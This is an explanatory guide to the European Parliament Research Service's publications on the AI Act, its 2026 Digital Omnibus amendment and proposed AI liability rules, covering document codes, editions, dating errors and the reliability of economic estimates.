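# European Parliament research publications on the AI Act and AI governance

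## The research service, its portal and its kinds of publication

The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) is the in-house research department of the European Parliament, the directly elected body that makes European Union law together with the governments of the member states. More than 300 people work there, according to EPRS's *Traineeship in the European Parliament* (2026), and they produce nearly 1,000 research publications a year, according to EPRS's *Publications* page. These are free for anyone to read. Some of them follow the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to its amendment in 2026. The publications carry the Parliament's name, but none of them states the Parliament's position.

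### How an EU law comes about

An EU law normally starts with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, then have to agree on a text. In the Parliament, the proposal goes to one or more committees. Each names a rapporteur, the Member of the European Parliament (MEP) who leads its work on the proposal and drafts its report, which is mostly a list of amendments. Once the committee and then the plenary (all MEPs sitting together) have backed the report, it becomes the Parliament's negotiating mandate. The Council agrees its own mandate. Negotiators from the Parliament, Council and Commission then work out a common text in meetings called trilogues, and the plenary and the Council each vote on the result.

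The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, took a little over seven months to go from proposal to final approval. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), an EPRS briefing, covers the first half of that process. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. The file went to the committees for the internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE), whose rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and the two committees adopted their joint report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The plenary approved the final text on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave the last approval by 29 June, when EUbusiness published *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial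 intelligence* (2026).

The plenary can therefore vote on the same file twice, and news that "Parliament has backed" a law may refer to either vote. According to EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026), in one week of November 2026 MEPs adopted a mandate to start negotiating on faster environmental assessments and approved a single-market package that negotiators had already settled in trilogue.

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, according to the summary on the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* page. It prohibits systems that pose an "unacceptable" risk. High-risk systems, which can harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, must meet a set of requirements to enter the EU market. Limited-risk systems, where the risk comes from a lack of transparency, carry a duty to inform people. Minimal-risk systems carry no further obligations. General-purpose models, which include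 the large language models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral, have separate rules, which are stricter for models powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. Parliament and Council added the chapter on these models, which was not in the 2021 proposal. The Act entered into force in August 2024, already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to EPRS's timeline note *AI Act* (2025).

### The service and the policy departments

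The Parliament formed EPRS on 1 November 2013 by combining its Library with its directorate for impact assessment and adding its first Members' Research Service. The Parliament's Bureau, which consists mainly of the president and vice-presidents, had created the directorate in 2012 (EPRS, 2020). In *What about an EP Think Tank?* (2013), a blog post from that December, EPRS staff promised readers a much wider range of products and services.

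The new service was created partly because the Parliament relied on the Commission for evidence. The Commission drafts legislative proposals and usually also the impact assessments that justify them, so MEPs without other research have to judge a proposal on the Commission's own evidence. *EPRS*, an entry in the European Commission's directory of knowledge services, describes the department as designed to increase MEPs' and committees' capacity to scrutinise and oversee the Commission.

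Two of the four directorates do most of the research, and they have different clients. The Members' Research Service works for every MEP. Its analysts write the briefings and short notes that appear online, and they also answer individual requests. Some of those answers are never made public. The European Parliament's *Sources* page mentions "tailored confidential briefing material for Members".

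The Directorate for Impact Assessment and Foresight works mainly for committees and typically produces studies. EPRS's *Expertise for better law-making* lists what a committee may ask for: a check on the Commission's impact assessment or an addition to it, an evaluation of a law already in force, an estimate of what EU action would add and what inaction would cost, or an assessment of a new technology. One unit also writes "initial appraisals" of the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, without waiting for a request. These appraisals depend on the Commission having written an assessment, and it did not write a separate one for the Digital Omnibus on AI, on the ground that the amendments were technical.

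The same directorate includes the Scientific Foresight Unit, which serves the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA). The panel's 27 MEPs guide studies and workshops on new technologies. The other two directorates run the library and the public enquiry service, and manage the department's resources.

Outside EPRS, the Parliament has policy departments, each serving a fixed group of committees. Readers easily confuse their work with that of EPRS because both appear in the same places. According to the European Parliament's *Policy departments and other sources of expertise available to committees*, IUST covers the civil liberties and legal affairs committees (LIBE and JURI), while ECTI covers the internal market committee. Department staff write some papers themselves and commission other studies from outside experts. Each committee's coordinators, the MEPs who speak for their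 political groups on the committee, decide which studies to commission. The experts then usually present their study at a committee meeting.

### Kinds of publication

The page limits below come from *European Parliament Research Service EPRS* (Dunn, 2016), a university librarian's guide. They are ten years old and best treated as approximate.

| Kind | Length | Author | Who asks for it | Updates |
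|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Legislation in Progress briefing | Up to 12 pages | Analyst in the Members' Research Service | EPRS decides; it covers all substantial proposals | New editions at key stages of the procedure |
| At a Glance note | About 2 pages | Usually EPRS staff, sometimes a policy department | Usually EPRS decides, often because of a coming vote | Some notes |
| Study | No set limit | Often an outside expert | Usually a committee | Normally none |
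| "What think tanks are thinking" | A short list of links | EPRS staff | EPRS decides | A fresh list when the topic returns |
| Legislative Train entry | A web page, also available as a PDF | EPRS analyst | EPRS decides | Monthly |

An EU Legislation in Progress briefing follows one proposed law. Niestadt's eight-page briefing has a typical layout, covering the problem, the proposal's main points, earlier positions of the Parliament and other institutions, the Commission's preparatory work, the views of interest groups and scholars, and the next steps. The survey of opinions is not exhaustive, according to an endnote. The format's weakness is that an edition can quickly go out of date. Niestadt's March 2026 edition stops before the trilogues, and the law was final three months later. The first page therefore refers readers to the Legislative Train for later news.

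At a Glance notes vary in purpose and length. EPRS publishes a batch on the main agenda items before each plenary session and a round-up afterwards. The label also covers summaries of outside work. For example, a note on an optional EU-wide tax regime, in the European Parliament's *Latest documents* list for April 2026, condenses a study by four outside authors. A policy department supplied the note to the tax subcommittee. Now that the notes are web pages, some run longer than the equivalent of two pages. The November round-up is listed on the site with an estimated reading time of eight minutes.

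*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025) is the example of a study most relevant to AI. A policy department commissioned it at the request of the legal affairs committee. Its outside author, Andrea Bertolini, describes the options and argues for strict liability for high-risk systems, under which a victim need not prove that anyone was at fault. An EPRS briefing would normally report such an argument as someone else's.

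The reading lists contain hardly any analysis. In the month the Parliament voted for the AI Act, Grajewski (2024) compiled one on AI, which has a paragraph of context followed by links to reports and commentaries by outside think tanks and research institutes. A quotation from one of those reports is attributable to the institute that wrote it, not to EPRS, which only links to it.

The Legislative Train Schedule is a website that presents each legislative file as a railway carriage. According to Soibinet and Sochacka (2017), policy analysts at the Members' Research Service keep it up to date. Users can browse by the Commission's political priorities or by parliamentary committee. They can also see how a file stood in an earlier month, according to the European Parliament's *About the Legislative Train*, so the site is useful for reconstructing what people knew at the time. The formal record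 is in the Legislative Observatory, a separate Parliament database dating from 1994. It keeps a procedure file for each proposal under a number such as 2025/0359(COD), which identifies the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### Reading a document code

Most of these documents have a code, which gives a quick answer to the question of who issued them. Take EPRS_BRI(2021)698792:

- EPRS is the issuing department.
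- BRI means briefing. ATA stands for At a Glance and STU for study.
- 2021 is the year in which the document first came out.
- 698792 is the document's serial number. The same number appears on the document itself with the letters PE and a dot, as PE 698.792.

Bertolini's paper on liability has the code IUST_STU(2025)776426. STU marks a study, and IUST is the policy department for citizens' rights, justice and institutional affairs, so the paper did not come from EPRS.

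The year in a document's code can be misleading. EPRS kept the 2021 code for its briefing on the AI Act, EPRS_BRI(2021)698792, even in the fourth edition, which dates from September 2024, after the law had entered into force. The AI Act timeline note has a 2025 code, although EPRS last updated it on 21 October 2026. Anyone citing these documents should give the edition or the date of the last update, because versions with the same code may differ considerably.

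The code doesn't indicate the author either, and BRI covers more than one kind of document. Grajewski's list of links, EPRS_BRI(2024)760389, has the same BRI label as a full analysis of a proposal.

### Whose view is it?

Niestadt's briefing is background material for MEPs and their staff. It ends with the standard disclaimer that its content is "the sole responsibility of its author(s)" and that no opinion in it should be taken for an official position of the Parliament. The Parliament's *Think Tank* home page has a similar notice for everything on that site.

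A briefing gives the account of a named analyst employed by the Parliament, while a commissioned study gives the opinion of a named outside expert. The same disclaimer covers both, but they need to be read differently. EPRS describes its mission as "independent, objective and authoritative" analysis, and its analysts mostly report what others want, whereas an outside expert may recommend a policy outright. For example, Bertolini recommends strict liability in a study for the legal affairs committee, and it would be wrong to attribute that recommendation to the European Parliament.

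Political documents differ from research papers because MEPs have voted on them. A committee report gives the position of a majority on that committee, which can still change. In their report on the omnibus, the IMCO and LIBE committees proposed giving providers three months to start marking AI-generated content. The Commission and the Council had proposed six, so the period still had to be negotiated. A plenary resolution gives the position of the Parliament as a whole, though it does not by itself make law. EPRS analysts keep to this distinction in their own work. Under the heading "Parliament's prior position", for example, Niestadt cites two plenary resolutions from autumn 2025 and no research papers. The EPRS papers appear at the end, in a list of supporting analysis. Reference numbers for committee reports begin with A, as in A-10-2026-0073, and those for texts adopted by the plenary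 begin with TA.

A notice directly below the disclaimer in the March 2026 briefing states that "AI was used to improve the readability of the text" and that the author has reviewed any AI-generated content. Responsibility therefore stays with Niestadt, as set out in the disclaimer. The notice does not identify the tool or the passages affected, and its mention of AI-generated content leaves open the possibility that AI did more than polish the text. This hardly matters for most purposes, but anyone who wants to quote the exact wording of a legal point should go to the legal text.

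### The portal, the blog and the newer site

The main public collection is the Think Tank portal on the Parliament's website. According to EPRS's *About* page, it holds all publications by the Parliament's research departments, so it includes both EPRS briefings and policy-department studies. EPRS also runs a blog, EPThinkTank, on WordPress.com. The blog occasionally carries guest posts from other parts of the Parliament, such as the policy department for external affairs.

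By November 2026 there was another site, called European Parliament Research. Its home page that month carried both EPRS notes and policy-department items, including one on gender bias and AI. Neither its home page nor the portal's explains how the two sites are related. The new site resembles the website that EPRS was still running separately in the autumn of 2026, with nearly the same menus and nearly the same internal site name in the page code. The Parliament most likely expanded the EPRS website to include the policy departments.

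It is unclear whether the research service plans to retire the older portal, which was still receiving new documents in October 2026, including a note on the American midterm elections. The old and new sites also overlap. The AI Act timeline note has an address on each, its text on the new site links to the portal for an older note, and its PDF is on the Parliament's main website. Both addresses end in the document code, so the code is safer to record than the link.

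## How EPRS has followed the AI Act, its 2026 amendment and national AI policy

EPRS's main document on the AI Act is a briefing that the analyst Tambiama Madiega wrote in 2021 and had revised three times by September 2024. Maria Niestadt's briefing on the Digital Omnibus on AI continues the account in 2026, and shorter notes and Legislative Train entries fill some of the gaps. Together they make a good history of the law, but several stayed out of date for months and a few contain clear mistakes.

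### Four editions of the AI Act briefing

When the first edition of the European Parliament briefing came out in November 2021, MEPs had barely begun work on the proposal, so Madiega could only describe what the Commission wanted and how people had reacted. The Commission wanted to ban four practices, including social scoring by public authorities, and to set requirements for AI in eight areas such as employment, education and policing. Much of the edition is about the legal definition of an "AI system". The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha and colleagues found it unclear and wanted the law to cover any computer system used in a high-risk area, while Martin Ebers and colleagues found it too broad. The edition hardly mentions general-purpose models. It comes closest when it reports a complaint from an industry group, the European Enterprises Alliance, that companies offering general-purpose tools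 or open-source models could not tell what they would be responsible for if someone else used them for a high-risk purpose.

By the second edition, in June 2023, ChatGPT had been out for seven months and general-purpose models had become a main subject. The plenary had just adopted its negotiating position, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. According to the European Parliament briefing, MEPs wanted providers of "foundation models", large models that other companies can build on, to assess and reduce the risks and register the models in an EU database. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that content came from AI and publish information about copyrighted training data. The overview on the first page wrongly dates the Council's position to December 2021, but the body text gives the correct date, December 2022.

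The third edition, from March 2024, is the first to describe something close to the final law, because negotiators had reached a deal in December 2023. Madiega shortened the account of the original proposal to make room for the agreed text. According to the briefing, all providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. A model that took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, keep assessing and reducing the risks, and report serious incidents. This edition also covers a "filter" requested by the Parliament, which exempts a system in a high-risk area from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm.

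Madiega's explanation of the 10^25 threshold is wrong, though. He describes the unit as operations per second, which measures how fast a computer runs, but the AI Act counts the total number of operations used in training, however long it takes. The fourth edition contains the same error, so anyone quoting the threshold should take the wording from Article 51 of the Act.

The fourth edition of the briefing, from September 2024, differs less from the third. It adds the dates of adoption and publication, and a passage on what MEPs could still do once the law was in force. They can object to the Commission's implementing and delegated acts (the detailed rules it adopts under the law) and to harmonised standards (technical specifications that companies can follow to show that they comply). The new edition also lists areas where new laws might follow, including AI at work and the energy use of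 AI.

The opinions of companies and campaign groups changed much less than the law did, and in all four editions nearly all of them are about the Commission's 2021 draft. For example, each edition cites the Centre for Data Innovation's estimate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, then notes that experts at the Centre for European Policy Studies disputed such figures. The estimate predates the rules on general-purpose models and the filter, so it would be a mistake to quote it from the 2024 edition as the cost of the law that passed.

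All four editions share the number PE 698.792, and readers can't tell them apart by their links either. The blog address for the briefing contains a date in November 2021, but the European Parliament page at that address shows the fourth edition, updated on 2 September 2024. Anyone who follows a footnote from 2022 will therefore find the 2024 text. Outside websites keep some of the earlier editions, including a copy of the first at Venice International University.

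### The Digital Omnibus briefing, part by part

The March 2026 briefing opens with the reasons for amending a law that did not yet fully apply. Member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce it, and the harmonised standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Companies were facing a deadline of 2 August 2026 without knowing in detail how to meet it. Niestadt then lists eleven changes that the Commission proposed. These caused most of the argument:

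- The high-risk rules would start only after the Commission had confirmed that standards or similar tools were available. Stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment and policing, would have six more months, and AI in products that already have EU safety rules would have twelve. The latest possible dates were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.
- Companies would no longer have to ensure "AI literacy", meaning that their staff understand AI well enough. The Commission and member states would promote it instead.
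- A provider that judged its own system not to be high-risk, because the system did only a narrow or procedural task, would no longer have to register it in the EU database.
- Companies could process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in any AI system. The existing Act allowed this only for high-risk systems.
- The Commission's AI Office would supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company provided both.

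The Commission estimated savings of up to €429.5 million a year. A little over half of that, €222.75 million, would come from removing the literacy duty. Delaying the high-risk rules would save between €68 million and €204 million, and extending some small-business concessions to slightly larger firms would save €2.5 million. These savings add up to roughly the headline figure only if the delay saves the maximum amount. If it saves the minimum, the total is about €293 million. Niestadt reports these figures without testing them, but she gives a reason to be careful with the Commission's estimates. Its original assessment of the AI Act put the maximum compliance cost for companies at €10,000, and it has since said that several of the costs could be higher.

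Niestadt is more pointed about the missing impact assessment, and compares the Commission's argument that the changes were technical with two of the EU's own rules. The Commission's better regulation toolbox requires an assessment if a proposal is likely to have a major impact, and whenever the Commission can choose between policy options. An agreement between the EU institutions calls for one "as a general rule" for initiatives in the Commission's work programme. Niestadt does not say whether the omnibus met these conditions, but it probably did. The Commission had announced a set of digital simplification proposals in its 2025 work programme, and it had a choice over the high-risk rules, since the Council and the Parliament's committees both preferred fixed dates to the Commission's flexible ones.

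The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, went further in *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026). It argued that the changes were substantive and that the lack of a full assessment left them open to legal challenge. It also called the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided". Its criticism covers the whole digital omnibus, including the separate proposal on data and cybersecurity.

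Niestadt's survey of opinion shows a fairly clear divide. Business groups welcomed the proposal and mostly wanted it to go further. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, asked for the high-risk rules to start a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In a joint letter, several business organisations asked for AI in products to come under each sector's safety laws. SME United, which represents small firms, cared most about having the standards and guidance before the rules began.

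The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and to the changes on literacy, registration and sensitive data. Campaign groups made similar points, and one, Corporate Europe Observatory, called the omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim and an EU-level testing environment for new AI systems, but they opposed dropping registration and weakening the literacy duty, and wanted strict limits on the use of sensitive data. Europe's main doctors' association took a similar position on registration, literacy and sensitive data.

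The Parliament's committees adopted, by a large majority, a report that gave both sides some of what they wanted. It included the fixed dates that CCIA Europe had asked for and lighter rules for AI in products. It also restored registration in a simplified form and kept a softer duty on companies to support AI literacy among their staff. Any such duty in the final law would reduce the Commission's estimated saving, because more than half of the estimate depended on removing the existing duty. The committees and the Council both added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

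MEPs also had a one-page version of the briefing before the plenary vote in March. *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) summarises the proposal, the Council's position and the committees' report, often in the same words as the briefing, but omits the savings, the impact assessment and the outside opinions. Its heading "European Parliament position" could also mislead, because the text below it describes the committees' report, on which the plenary had not yet voted.

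The internal market committee also had an outside study from the consultancy Visionary Analytics. In *A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) looked for links and possible overlaps between EU digital laws, with the aim of streamlining them. They finished the manuscript in February, a month before the committee vote. The study came through a policy department, so it isn't on Niestadt's list of supporting analysis, which contains only EPRS papers.

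### From the committee vote to the final law

The rest of the procedure took about four months. The plenary adopted its mandate on 26 March, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, according to Niestadt's summary on the EPRS blog. The two committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026).

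The plenary was less united than the committee votes suggested. On 16 June, 423 MEPs voted in favour, 57 voted against and 174 (more than a quarter of those taking part) abstained, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). An EPRS briefing that stops at the committee stage does not show this division.

The March briefing also lacks some of the substance. The announcement of the deal gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for marking AI-generated content, a grace period of four months, between the committees' three and the Council's six. The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also amends the machinery regulation, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records. The Commission's proposal had covered only the AI Act and the civil aviation rules.

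### How one date aged

The start of the high-risk rules is the date that most companies would look up, and EPRS documents have given several answers.

| Document | Start of the high-risk rules | Later state of the document |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act briefing, September 2024 | 24 months after the Act's entry into force, so August 2026; 36 months for AI in regulated products | Still the edition on the portal in April 2026 |
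| Timeline note, June 2025 | 2 August 2026, the general date of application | Unchanged in late June 2026; updated by 21 October 2026 |
| Omnibus briefing, March 2026 | Under negotiation | Portal page unchanged at the end of April 2026; blog summary later extended to the June vote |
| Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, July 2026 | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | In force since 27 July 2026 |

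In *AI Act implementation timeline*, Marcelin and Killmayer (2025) wrote cautiously that the Act "in its current state" should be fully effective by 2027. They also described the delay in standards that later led to the postponement. The Commission had given the standards bodies until 30 April 2025, but journalists were already reporting that the work would run into 2026. The note's box on standards therefore gave readers good reason to doubt the August date.

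In late June 2026 the PDF still had that date, although the Parliament had approved the postponement on 16 June. The note was technically correct, because the old deadline remained law until the omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. But a company reading the note in June would not have learned that a delay was nearly certain. EPRS has since updated it.

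The omnibus briefing was updated unevenly. On 30 April, the Niestadt page on the portal still described the March plenary vote as a future event. The blog page is dated February 2026 and its introduction also treats the March vote as still to come, but a few paragraphs later it reports the Parliament's approval in June. In October, it still did not mention the law's entry into force. The briefing's advice to check the Legislative Train for news is sensible as long as the Train entry is correct.

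### Two Legislative Train entries

The AI Act entry is a long summary of the law's history, and in May 2026 it gave two dates for the same vote. In one paragraph, the Parliament endorsed the Act "in March 2023", by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions. In a later paragraph, it adopted the Act in March 2024. The first date can't be right, because the sentence before it describes the deal of December 2023. The entry also didn't mention the omnibus, although negotiators had agreed to change the Act more than two weeks earlier. Niestadt, who wrote the entry, obviously knew about the amendment. It was probably left out because each Train entry follows one legislative file, and the omnibus has its own entry.

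The European Parliament's entry *AI liability directive*, which covers a proposal on compensation for harm caused by AI, had a different fault. In April 2026 it still said that the rapporteur "aims to publish" a draft report in June 2025, with a committee vote to follow in January 2026 and a plenary vote in February. The Commission had withdrawn the proposal in October 2025, which the entry mentions in two short sentences at the end. The entry seems to have been updated there without any revision of the earlier paragraphs, so it helps to read the last paragraph of a Train entry first.

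The Legislative Observatory is the place to settle such questions. The steps are simple:

1. Take the procedure number from the EPRS document. For the AI Act it is 2021/0106(COD).
2. Open the procedure file under that number and find the formal step in question.
3. If the point matters, open the adopted text itself, which has its own date and reference.

The Observatory's European Parliament summary dates the AI Act vote to 13 March 2024 and gives the same count, 523 to 46 with 49 abstentions. The European Parliament resolution has that date in its title. *Procedure 2021/0106/COD* on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legal texts, also matches and shows the vote of 14 June 2023 as a separate, earlier step. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Artificial intelligence liability directive* lists that directive's withdrawal under 6 October 2025.

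These records also help reconcile dates that look contradictory. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 8 July 2026 as the omnibus's adoption date, while Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the Council's adoption to 29 June. Both dates are defensible, because the Council voted in June and 8 July is the date in the regulation's title, which for EU laws of this kind is the date of signature.

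Saved versions of the Legislative Train are still useful for looking back at the AI Act's progress. The October 2023 entry, for example, describes the trilogues as ongoing (European Parliament, 2023).

### Enforcement and national AI policy

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a short EPRS note from March 2026, describes how the Commission and member states divide enforcement. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, and each country needs at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market, can demand documents and impose fines, and serves as the country's single point of contact.

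Member states had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025. Seven months later, the Commission's public list had single points of contact for only eight of the 27 countries, according to Marcelin. This is strong evidence of delay, though the list doesn't show how far the other 19 had got. Marcelin also cites researchers who warn that leaving so much to national authorities could make enforcement uneven. The omnibus proposal would have moved some supervision to the AI Office, but the Council asked to keep national authorities in charge in areas such as law enforcement, border management and finance.

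EPRS covers the EU's own AI strategy in a separate briefing, "Making Europe an AI continent" (Niestadt, September 2025). The title echoes the AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission's April 2025 programme to expand computing capacity, data, skills and the use of AI. The briefing is a better starting point than the AI Act briefings for questions about investment and industrial policy.

The AI Act and omnibus briefings contain almost nothing on the AI strategies of individual member states. The first edition of Madiega's briefing mentions the national AI strategy of the United Kingdom, which is not a member state. Madiega names the national parliaments that sent comments on the 2021 proposal (Czech, Portuguese, Polish and German) but doesn't describe what they wrote. EPRS may cover national strategies in other publications, so readers interested in French or Polish AI policy, for example,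 could search the Think Tank portal by country.

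## Studies that assess proposed laws: the case of AI liability

An assessment study, unlike a briefing, estimates what a proposed law would do and often recommends changes. For example, the EPRS briefing of February 2023 on the proposed AI liability directive describes the text and the doubts academics and interest groups had about it. The EPRS study of September 2024 on the same proposal recommends that MEPs turn it into a different and much wider law.

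A European added value assessment compares EU action with separate action by the member states. It often accompanies a request from the Parliament for the Commission to propose a law. If the Commission refuses, a 2016 agreement between the institutions obliges it to give reasons and to respond to the analysis of added value (Evas, 2020, *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*). A large estimate of added value is therefore useful to MEPs who want a law, which is a good reason to check how EPRS arrived at it. A complementary impact assessment starts from an existing proposal and fills gaps in the Commission's own assessment of it.

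### One injury under three liability rules

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide how urgently emergency patients need a doctor. The system gives low priority to a woman having a heart attack. She waits four hours and her heart suffers permanent damage. She suspects that the system missed her symptoms because the developer trained it mostly on men's records.

| Rule | What she must prove | How the defendant can escape | Result if everyone took proper care |
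|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | The developer was careless; the carelessness led to the low score; the low score led to the damage | Cast doubt on any of the three | No compensation |
| Fault with a presumption of causality (the Commission's 2022 proposal) | The developer broke a duty, such as the AI Act's rules on training data; the breach is reasonably likely to have influenced the score; the score led to the damage | Show that the breach did not affect the score, for instance by retraining the system on balanced data and getting the same result | No compensation |
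| Strict liability (the Parliament's 2020 request) | The operation of the system led to the damage | Show that the damage had another cause; having taken care is no defence | Compensation |

Under ordinary fault rules, she would probably fail to prove that the carelessness caused the score, because she can't see how the system produced it. The 2022 proposal would have let a court order the developer to hand over evidence about a high-risk system, and presume a breach of duty if the developer refused. Once she had established the breach and its likely influence on the score, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the score. But she would still have received nothing if the developer had followed all the rules and the system had simply made a mistake.

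Under the Parliament's version, she would instead sue the hospital, as the system's operator, and the hospital's compulsory insurance would pay. This assumes that the law's list of high-risk systems included hospital triage.

### The 2020 estimates

In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, Evas (2020) surveyed the liability rules of 19 member states and estimated the value of common EU rules. The estimates for 2030, as quoted in Maéva EB's *EPRS's New Study on Civil Liability Regime for AI*, are €54.8 billion from more research and development, and about €498.3 billion with broader effects.

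The study's account of its method, reproduced in Civile.it's *Dossier sulle responsabilità da Intelligenza artificiale* (2020), describes a calculation in two steps. Evas first estimated how much the economy would gain if clearer liability rules led companies to invest more in AI research. She then added the value of fewer accidents, effects on health and the environment, tax revenue and benefits to users. These additions make up about €443 billion, or almost nine-tenths of the larger figure. That total is probably better read as a rough measure of social benefit than as a forecast of GDP.

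The data came from two earlier EPRS studies, one from 2018 on self-driving vehicles and one from 2019 on robotics and AI. Evas described the new figures as preliminary and warned that both earlier studies gave "only very partial results" because they were limited to particular sectors or kinds of effect.

*Cost of non-Europe in robotics and artificial intelligence* (Martens and Garrez, 2019) is much less encouraging than the 2020 headline. It used a model of the whole economy to compare common EU liability rules with the existing patchwork. If the rules only increased research, GDP in 2030 would be 0.04% higher. If they also sped up the use of robots and AI, but without extra investment, GDP would be 0.11% lower and employment 0.37% lower, because machines would displace workers faster than new jobs appeared. With extra investment, GDP would be 0.03% higher, but employment would still be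 0.23% lower. The summary calls the overall effect "highly uncertain", but the abstract on the title page mentions only the 0.04% GDP gain.

That percentage is also hard to reconcile with €54.8 billion. The EU's GDP was about €14 trillion in 2019, and 0.04% of that is less than €6 billion. The larger figure may be a total for the whole decade, or Evas may have assumed a stronger effect on research. Anyone quoting it should check the calculation in Chapter 6 of the study and say whether the amount is annual or cumulative.

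Both studies assume that common rules would make companies more willing to invest in AI and customers more willing to use it. A 2020 survey gives some support for this. Of the companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, 43% named liability as an obstacle, more than named any other external one, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)496* (2022). But the survey doesn't show that a strict EU regime would have reassured these companies. The think tank ECIPE used a similar argument against new liability rules. Its *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU* found that legal uncertainty has a significant effect on the value that EU industries produce, especially in software and other digital sectors, and argued that the reform of product liability would add to the risks.

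In September 2020, EPRS published a second assessment, on a possible EU framework for AI ethics. Evas estimated that the framework could add up to €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. The estimate came from a computable general equilibrium model, which represents the economy as a set of connected markets and calculates how a change in one affects the others. Evas entered changes in labour supply and demand, demand for products, investment and productivity, and based their size largely on interviews and a small survey of experts conducted in several rounds. There was no good historical data, and no agreed definition of AI or of what an ethics law would contain.

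Some of the detailed results are difficult to believe. Under one of the two policy options, common rules on AI ethics would raise employment in construction by 9.3%, the largest gain of any sector, and it is not obvious why the effect there would be so large. The model can make the experts' guesses consistent with one another without making them accurate. Evas acknowledged that the limitations had affected the results, which were "initial, indicative" and needed checking against more data.

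Both sets of figures are now more than six years old and predate ChatGPT. The ethics study forecast between €182 billion and €244.5 billion in extra GDP within five years if the EU acted in 2020. The AI Act came years later and its high-risk rules do not apply yet, so the forecast has not been fairly tested. The other forecast has not been tested either, because no EU law on AI liability exists.

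The figures are best treated as evidence of what the Parliament's researchers thought EU action might achieve under favourable assumptions. Adding the liability and ethics totals would be wrong, because they use different methods and both count benefits from the wider use of AI. People still quote the figures. In February 2025, CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025) cited the €498.3 billion as a reason for a new law. The paper said "up to" and mentioned the broader effects, but left out the study's warning that the figure was preliminary.

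### From the Parliament's resolution to the Commission's proposal

MEPs used the liability study within a month. On 20 October 2020, the Parliament voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the Commission to propose a regulation on AI liability (European Parliament, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, 2020). The resolution lists the study among the documents it takes into account, along with an expert group's report on liability and earlier studies for the Parliament. It does not repeat the €498.3 billion figure.

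The study came too late to shape the first version of the report. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was JURI's rapporteur, had set out detailed recommendations for a regulation in *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime* (Voss, 2020) on 4 May, more than four months before EPRS published its figures. The study may still have helped to win votes or influenced later changes.

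The resolution wanted operators of high-risk AI systems to be strictly liable and to carry insurance, as car owners do. Compensation would be capped at €2 million for death or injury, and €1 million for damage to property or for serious non-physical harm that led to a financial loss. For all other AI systems, liability would depend on fault, but the operator would have to prove it was not at fault. The resolution also said that the EU did not need to give AI systems legal personality. Martens and Garrez had similarly rated the legal feasibility of "electronic personhood" as low a year earlier.

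The Commission took a more cautious approach in September 2022, when it proposed two directives. One would revise the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The other, the AI liability directive, included a presumption of causality but left out the strict liability that the Parliament had asked for. The Commission's internal quality-control body had rated a draft of the impact assessment "positive with reservations", according to its *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022).

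### The 2024 complementary impact assessment

JURI put the AI liability directive aside until the AI Act was finished, and asked EPRS for a complementary impact assessment. EPRS gave the work to Philipp Hacker, a legal scholar who knew the subject very well and had already criticised the proposal in public. Hacker (2022), *The European AI Liability Directives*, calls the Commission's two proposals a "half-hearted approach" in its subtitle, so his opinion was fairly predictable. That doesn't make the study's arguments wrong, but the study shouldn't count as independent support for the earlier paper.

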